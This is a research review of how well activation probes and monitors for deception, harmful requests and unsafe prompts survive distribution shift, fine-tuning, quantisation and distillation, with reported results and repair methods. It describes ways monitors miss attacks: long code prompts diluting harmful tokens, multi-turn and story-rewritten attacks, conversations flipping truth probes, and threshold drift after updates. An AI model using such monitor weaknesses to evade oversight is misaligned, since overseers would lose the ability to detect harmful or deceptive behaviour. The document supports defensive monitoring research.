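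Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, judged probes mainly by their o.o.d. scores. They fitted five kinds of probe to the same model, some reading only the last token and others combining all the relevant ones. On i.i.d. examples of deception, all five had an AUROC of at least 0.948. On o.o.d. examples, the best probe scored 0.722. The probe that had scored 0.948 on i.i.d. examples came second, with 0.696, and the one that had scored 0.996 came last, with 0.571. Probes can therefore be underspecified just as networks can, and i.i.d. scores near the maximum don't help us choose between them.

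The size of the drop depended on how much the new data resembled the training data. In the training data, the assistant's words were the same in honest and deceptive examples, and only the preceding instructions differed. One of the two out-of-distribution tests, with 54 examples, used the same format, and the best probe scored 0.99. In the other, the honest and deceptive answers differed, and no probe scored above 0.71. A probe could do well on the first test by detecting the kind of instructions the model had received rather than lies. For a probe that detects high-stakes situations, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.77 when the inputs changed from single synthetic messages to real conversations.

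Testing a probe on new topics is therefore not enough if the spurious feature is also present in those topics. *Rift* (2026) reports a deception probe that transferred perfectly between subjects such as geography and science. But every lying prompt opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected this template rather than deception.

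Small models may make these results look worse than they would be on current ones. Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.96 on the test where theirs managed 0.71. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested 31 models with up to a trillion parameters and found that detectors of prompted lying improved as the models became more capable. (The same kinds of probe did much worse on models that had been trained to lie, but there the weights had changed too.)

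Some of these failures may have both causes. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for one type of truth, such as empirical or ethical truth, often transfer poorly to another, but a single probe trained on all the types does well. The paper infers that models have both general and type-specific truth directions. The joint probe's success doesn't prove that a general direction exists, because if a model encodes one type of truth along $a_1$ and another along an orthogonal direction $a_2$, a probe with $w=a_1+a_2$ works on both. The paper's other experiments are better evidence because they erase directions from the activations, which can separate general directions from specific ones.

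### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues ran into these problems with their probes for detecting cyberattack requests. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in computer code, with prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. They also tested conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several messages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
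|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest rolling average | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 10% | 0% | 21% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

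The failure on long prompts comes largely from how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score $+3$ each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score $-1$ each. The average over all the tokens is $-0.9996$, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more heavily. But even if each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens receive only 10% of the total weight, and the score is still $-0.6$.

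Taking the highest score instead of an average avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If one ordinary token in a million scores high by accident, and these accidents are independent, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one. This may be why the probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens raised so many false alarms. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single odd token is less likely to trigger it.

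This probe's training data contained no long prompts, yet it missed only 3% of the long-prompt attacks. So the network must encode harmful requests much the same way in long prompts as in short ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

The selected probe did worse on multi-turn attacks, missing 26% of those in the test even though its training data included conversations of this kind. It also missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. The language model missed fewer of both, so the prompts contain clues that the probe missed. These results don't show whether the activations lack that information or the probe fails to use it.

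Two other changes helped Kramár and colleagues. They trained each kind of probe with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss, though this typically helped much less than a better design did. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they had picked, probably because the validation data didn't include enough of the relevant shifts. They also let the probe decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

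### When the encoding itself changes

In all these examples, the information was usually still there, but the probe failed to read it. Haller and colleagues looked for cases where the information itself becomes harder to read. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, and trained new probes on each altered set. Because each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of text, a spurious feature of the original data couldn't explain a failure.

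Haller and colleagues found that probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on plain statements. The AUROC fell steadily as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less like the model's training data, which they measured by the probability the model assigned to the text. Non-linear probes declined about as fast as linear ones. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model normally answered correctly. Translation also lowered the AUROC, although it didn't lower the probability the model assigned to the text.

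Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is tied to the surface form of a statement. That may go too far, because enough typos can hide the meaning from any reader, and the probes used only the final token's activations, so the information may have been elsewhere. The results do show that retraining a probe won't always fix it. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined most steeply, but Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes transferred better in larger models. The two studies tested different things. Marks and Tegmark moved a probe from one set of statements to another, while Haller and colleagues fitted a new probe to each altered set.

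Activations can also change in their general shape. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how much of a vector's squared length comes from its largest entries:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{top }10\%}h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

In the last layer, this share rose when mathematics problems were harder, multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, prompts were longer, or prompts contradicted what the model had learned. The trend is clear only in averages over many inputs, and it is much weaker in the middle layers, which most of the probes above read. It therefore probably doesn't explain their failures.

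A change in the overall size of the activations would not affect $S$, but it could still make a probe with a fixed threshold fail. Suppose a probe flags any score above 2, and harmful prompts usually score 3 while harmless ones score 1. If a new kind of input halved every activation, the scores would be 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe would flag nothing. Its AUROC would not change, because harmful prompts would still score higher than harmless ones. Anyone who plans to use a fixed threshold should therefore measure both the AUROC and the accuracy at that threshold on shifted inputs.

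The most direct evidence that a direction can change its meaning comes from conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and recorded its activations as it processed each possible answer. They fitted a linear probe for whether the answer was factual, using generic questions such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. For each question $q$ they compared the probe's scores $\phi$ for the right answer $a^+$ and the wrong answer $a^-$, and added up the differences:

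$$\text{margin}=\sum_q\left[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\right]$$

Lampinen and colleagues first gave the model a prompt announcing "opposite day" and a few examples of inverted answers. The margin became negative, meaning that the probe now scored wrong answers as more factual than correct ones. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was expected to give. To rule this out, they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data and obtained a probe that still scored correct answers as more factual after the opposite-day prompt.

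They then fed the model long conversations, one about its own consciousness and another in which it claims spiritual powers and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, even with the improved probe. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 78% to 0% on questions about the spiritual topic but only from 99% to 95% on generic questions. The researchers added the spiritual conversation partly because the right answers about consciousness are open to dispute.

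The change seems to depend on the role the conversation gives the model. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes changed the margin much less. The full conversations also had a much smaller effect on a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters. The experimenters tried only a few conversations and don't know the mechanism.

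The result is bad for anyone monitoring a chatbot, because the probe would label false claims as factual just when the conversation had gone astray. But the encoding of factuality may not have changed. The probe may instead have read something like "what this speaker would assert", a spurious feature that the opposite-day examples didn't fully remove. Lampinen and colleagues fitted the probe only to generic questions. Someone could fit a new one to questions about a conversation's topic, asked at its end, and then try it on the same questions asked at the start. If it worked at both points, the model would have had a stable direction for factuality that the first probe missed.

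## Do probes survive updates to the network?

Developers often compress, fine-tune or replace a language model after releasing it, and a probe trained on the old version may misread the new one. To test this, researchers train a probe on the base model, freeze the probe, update the model, and score the probe again on the same labelled examples run through the new version. Unlike in the previous section, the inputs stay the same and the weights change.

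### Compression and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan ran this test on two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes read four properties: whether a request is harmful, whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a text contains personal information, and whether a prompt that sounds unsafe really is. Duan calls the probe for the last property the refusal probe, because a model should refuse only the prompts that are unsafe.

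Duan updated the models in twelve ways, five of them kinds of quantisation and seven kinds of fine-tuning:

- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory.
- LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. At Duan's setting, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs only 131,072 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. Engineers can keep the correction separate or merge it into $W$.
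- QLoRA trains the same kind of correction on top of a quantised model.

The study had 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and probe seed. Duan scored the probes by AUC, also called AUROC.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
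| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The quantisation ranges cover three families of methods. According to Duan, the contrast arises because quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to keep the model's function the same, and this seems to leave the activations nearly the same too.

The study is smaller than it looks from the number of cells. The cells come from 21 updated models, and because merging a correction barely changes the activations, only eight of these are distinct fine-tuned models. Still, Duan retrained the safety LoRA with other seeds and got similar results, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain them.

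How well a probe survived depended nearly as much on the property it was trained to detect as on the kind of update. The next table covers all updates together. Recall at 1% false alarms is the share of positive examples a probe flags when its threshold is set so that it also flags 1% of negative examples.

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
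|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

Duan suggests that personal details are narrow, surface-level information, which a model may encode along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove personal information, so it may have changed exactly what the probe was reading.

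For the high-stakes probes, median AUC hardly fell, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 points. A monitor that screens millions of harmless requests has to work at a low false-alarm rate, so it can get much worse in practice even when its AUC barely changes. These recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate allows at most one false alarm. The high-stakes examples were also synthetic.

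### Is the information still there?

In each of 42 cells, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model's activations. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost. A linear probe could therefore still read the property from the updated models, but the old probes no longer matched how the models encoded it.

A new probe trained after an update can even make fewer errors than the old probe did before it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truth probes on OLMo 3 at successive stages of post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. With any number of labels, probes trained on the post-trained versions made fewer errors than probes trained on the base model.

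Refitting a probe doesn't always recover so much. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The remaining drop may mean that the model lost some of the information, or that a linear probe can no longer read it.

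### Repairing a probe without labels

Labelled examples can be expensive or confidential, so Duan also tried to repair the probes without them. The method works like this:

1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through both the base model and the updated model, and record the two activations $h_i$ and $h'_i$ for each prompt.
2. Find a matrix $A$ that turns the new activations back into the old ones as closely as possible, for example by minimising $\sum_i\lVert Ah'_i-h_i\rVert^2$.
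3. For every new input, apply the frozen probe to $Ah'$ instead of $h'$.

This is equivalent to using a converted probe with weights $A^\top w$. In the toy network from an earlier section, a rotation turned the hidden vector $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(-x_2,x_1)$ and broke the probe $w=(1,0)$. Two unlabelled inputs are enough to find the matrix $A$ that undoes this rotation. The converted probe is then $A^\top w=(0,1)$, the same as the retrained probe.

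Duan tried this on 216 cells. The probe had failed in 111 of them, and realignment repaired them all. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, but the typical repair did much better. For personal information, the best label-free repair restored the AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depends on pairing each prompt's activations from before the update with the same prompt's activations afterward.

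### The threshold also needs checking

As with shifted inputs, a fixed threshold can fail after an update even if the AUC doesn't change. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every prompt's score, harmful or harmless, the AUC stays the same, but the threshold now flags about 9% of the harmless prompts.

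Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this in 16 published updates to language models. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each and the rest on one, for a total of 18 comparisons. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then froze both the probe and the threshold. All 18 comparisons would have met Duan's criteria, and the AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but after the update the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

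The largest rise in false alarms, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came when Mistral 7B changed from a base model to a chat model. After a later update to the chat model, the probe instead became less likely to flag anything, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

CKA didn't reveal the problem either. It was at least 0.993 at every layer between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, yet the false-alarm rate roughly tripled.

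Most of these failures occurred because the update changed the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. Shire and Kim registered in advance the prediction that these two numbers would account for the change in the false-alarm rate in 63 combinations of update and layer, and the prediction held to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of them.

A developer can correct the false-alarm rate by running the harmless prompts that set the original threshold through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold doesn't make the probe more accurate, however. After the Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before.

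This step is still needed after realignment. With a freely fitted linear map, the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons (the original 18 plus nine with Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes). With a map restricted to rotations, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Another approach makes the probe's input less dependent on a particular set of weights. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by how similar its activation is to each anchor's:

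$$r(x)=\big(\cos(h(x),h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(h(x),h(a_k))\big)$$

Suppose two anchors have the activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a new input has the activation $(3,4)$, so its relative representation is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. If training rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, the anchors move to $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the input moves to $(-4,3)$, but its cosines with the anchors are still 0.6 and 0.8. A probe that takes the relative representation as input therefore gives the same output as before. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number also leaves the cosines unchanged.

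Other changes do affect the cosines. If every activation shifts by $(1,0)$, they become 0.71 and 1, which is why it helps to centre the activations first. If the first neuron's activation grows tenfold, they become 0.99 and 0.13.

Moschella and colleagues used relative representations to combine parts of separately trained networks. They trained image autoencoders with different seeds, then connected one network's encoder to another's decoder. This raised the average reconstruction error from 1.6 to 100.6 with ordinary representations, but only from 2.8 to 8.2 with relative ones.

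Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, applied the idea to probes, using angles instead of cosines. In one test, they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The probes had to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. The prompts came from XSTest, the dataset that Duan used for the refusal probe. The table gives the average loss in AUROC points across the different fine-tuning settings:

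| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

Joining six layers clearly helped, but resistance to rotation can't be the reason. Bakker and Louizos compared the updated model's activations with anchor activations from the old model, and the cosines stay the same under a rotation only if the anchors rotate too. In the example above, comparing the rotated input with the old anchors would give $(-0.8,\,0.6)$ instead of $(0.6,\,0.8)$.

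Computing the anchors' activations with the updated model instead usually made the one-layer probes lose less. The six-layer probes didn't improve overall and did clearly worse in two of the eight settings. Much of the six-layer probes' advantage may come from reading six layers at once. An ordinary probe on the same six layers would have been a useful comparison.

### From one model to another

Rotation matters more when a probe moves between separately trained models, because nothing aligns their activation spaces. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have activation vectors with the same number of dimensions, but when Bakker and Louizos applied ordinary probes trained on one model to the other, the probes did no better than chance on the study's main tasks.

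For anchored probes, each model computed its own activations for the anchors. The researchers trained probes on several models, chose the one that transferred best among those models, and applied it to a held-out model. Transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the AUROC above chance of a probe trained on the held-out model, depending on the task. On one set of safety prompts, for example, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for the probe trained on the held-out model.

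Some transferred probes failed completely. One, trained to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem correctly, scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS 20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. GPT-OSS 20B therefore represented the information, but in a form that the transferred probe couldn't use.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. Across 30 pairs of models, difference-of-means probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on three tasks in which the label depends only on the prompt. Over four tasks, the rotated probes' AUROC was 0.11 to 0.19 higher than with Bakker and Louizos's method.

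More flexible maps reconstructed the old activations on the 600 sentences more accurately but transferred probes less well. They shrank some directions much more than others, and the heavily shrunk directions included some that the probes needed. Choosing a map by its reconstruction accuracy could therefore mean choosing one that transfers probes worse.

Transfer was also worse for properties of the model's own behaviour. A probe that predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user had an AUROC of 0.82 on its own model but 0.62 after transfer to another. Part of the reason is that different models change their answers on different prompts, so even a perfect copy of the first model's probe would often be wrong about the second.

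A new probe trained on a few labelled examples can work as well as a transferred one. Alpman and Altun's transferred probes did about as well as new probes trained on at most 4 labelled examples for recognising unsafe prompts, about 20 for judging truthfulness and 57 for a mathematics task. Transfer therefore makes most sense when the old labelled data are gone or confidential.

### How a probe can survive a rotation

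*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested a much larger update. DeepSeek had distilled its R1 model into a set of much smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning existing base models on 800,000 examples produced with R1. Tsatsos trained probes on four of the base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to detect unsafe prompts. He then applied the probes unchanged to the distilled models and to the ordinary chat models made from the same bases.

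For each model, Tsatsos also computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. This direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second dataset that they had not been trained on.

One reason is that 30 degrees is a fairly small rotation. If two round clouds of points rotate by an angle $\theta$ and the probe stays fixed, the distance between the clouds' centres along the probe's direction shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$, which is 0.87 for 30 degrees. If the centres were two standard deviations apart, the probe's AUC would fall from 0.92 to 0.89. A 90-degree rotation, as in the toy network, would reduce it to 0.5.

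In the distilled models, the probes also kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% this calculation predicts. This can happen when an update adds a difference between safe and unsafe prompts in a direction that the probe ignores. Suppose the average unsafe prompt is at $(1,0)$ and the average safe prompt at $(-1,0)$, and the probe reads only the first coordinate. After an update, the averages are $(1,\,0.58)$ and $(-1,\,-0.58)$. The direction between them has rotated by 30 degrees, but their first coordinates are the same. If the spread along the first coordinate hasn't changed either, the probe separates the prompts exactly as well as before.

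Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory, since it rests on four model families and 450 prompts. The successors also separated safe and unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models did, which helps offset any loss. The rotation wasn't specific to safety, since distillation rotated directions built from unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts.

The threshold was again a problem. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, and on the distilled models the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them.

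### Why do the findings differ?

Duan's small LoRA updates often broke probes, but a far larger distillation did almost no harm in Tsatsos's study. The amount of training therefore can't be the main explanation. The property being probed is a better explanation, because Tsatsos tested the same distinction as Duan's refusal probe, which was the most stable of Duan's four probes.

But Bakker and Louizos also tested that distinction, partly on the same Qwen2.5 7B model, and their ordinary probes lost 5 to 8 points on average. In Duan's study, at most 12% of the fine-tuned cells for this property lost 5 points or more. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, and Bakker and Louizos trained specifically on refusals, though one of Duan's updates also targeted safety behaviour. So knowing the property and the model isn't enough to predict whether a probe will survive.

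The choice of layer matters in some studies. Duan found that QLoRA damaged probes most in the middle layers. The choice of layer made little difference in Tsatsos's data, where a difference-of-means probe lost only 0.03 AUC even at the worst layer of any network.

Which tokens the probe reads at that layer may also matter. Duan's probes used only the last token of the prompt, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message. Since a chat model starts its answer from the last token, fine-tuning that changes the answer could plausibly affect the representation at that token most.

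The stage of training seems to matter more than the number of updates. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across versions of Olmo. The three post-trained versions had almost identical directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

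Shire and Kim saw a similar pattern in OLMo 2. The first round of fine-tuning increased false alarms almost sixfold, while the two later rounds each changed them by about 5%. But the first round also changed the prompt format, which could account for part of the increase.

The effect of reinforcement learning varies. In an early run, Tsatsos found that models trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone had nearly the same activations as the base, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. But the coding model described above became much harder for a frozen probe to read as reinforcement learning continued.

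### Steering directions and learned features

Researchers also use directions in activation space to steer a model, which means changing its behavior by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and moved them between base, chat and mathematics versions of the same model. In several cases, the moved vectors gave 28% to 74% of the improvement that the receiving model got from its own vectors. A steering vector can therefore still help after fine-tuning, but it loses more than most of Tsatsos's probes did.

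An engineer can also build a steering effect into the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this in five chat models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. One edit, which made the models refuse less often, lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning but only 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit itself on average, so checking that an edit is still in the weights doesn't show that it still works.

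The evidence on sparse autoencoders is similar to that on probes. Tsatsos describes a 2024 experiment in which Kissane and others trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Mistral 7B and used it on the chat version. When they replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 98.85% of its ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% when the autoencoder was trained on the chat model itself. The same approach reconstructed activations poorly in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

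Fine-tuning may also affect some features much more than others. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical reasoning and found that a small share of the features accounted for most of the change. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) found broader changes in small transformers. After fine-tuning, the features matched less well than one would expect for two similar models trained separately on the same data.

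A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature still means the same thing. Tsatsos, Galichin and others found in 2026 that autoencoders trained on base models reconstructed chat models' activations only 7% to 8% less accurately. The old features were still relevant, but they activated in different patterns, so a researcher who reuses an autoencoder should check its feature descriptions against texts run through the new model.
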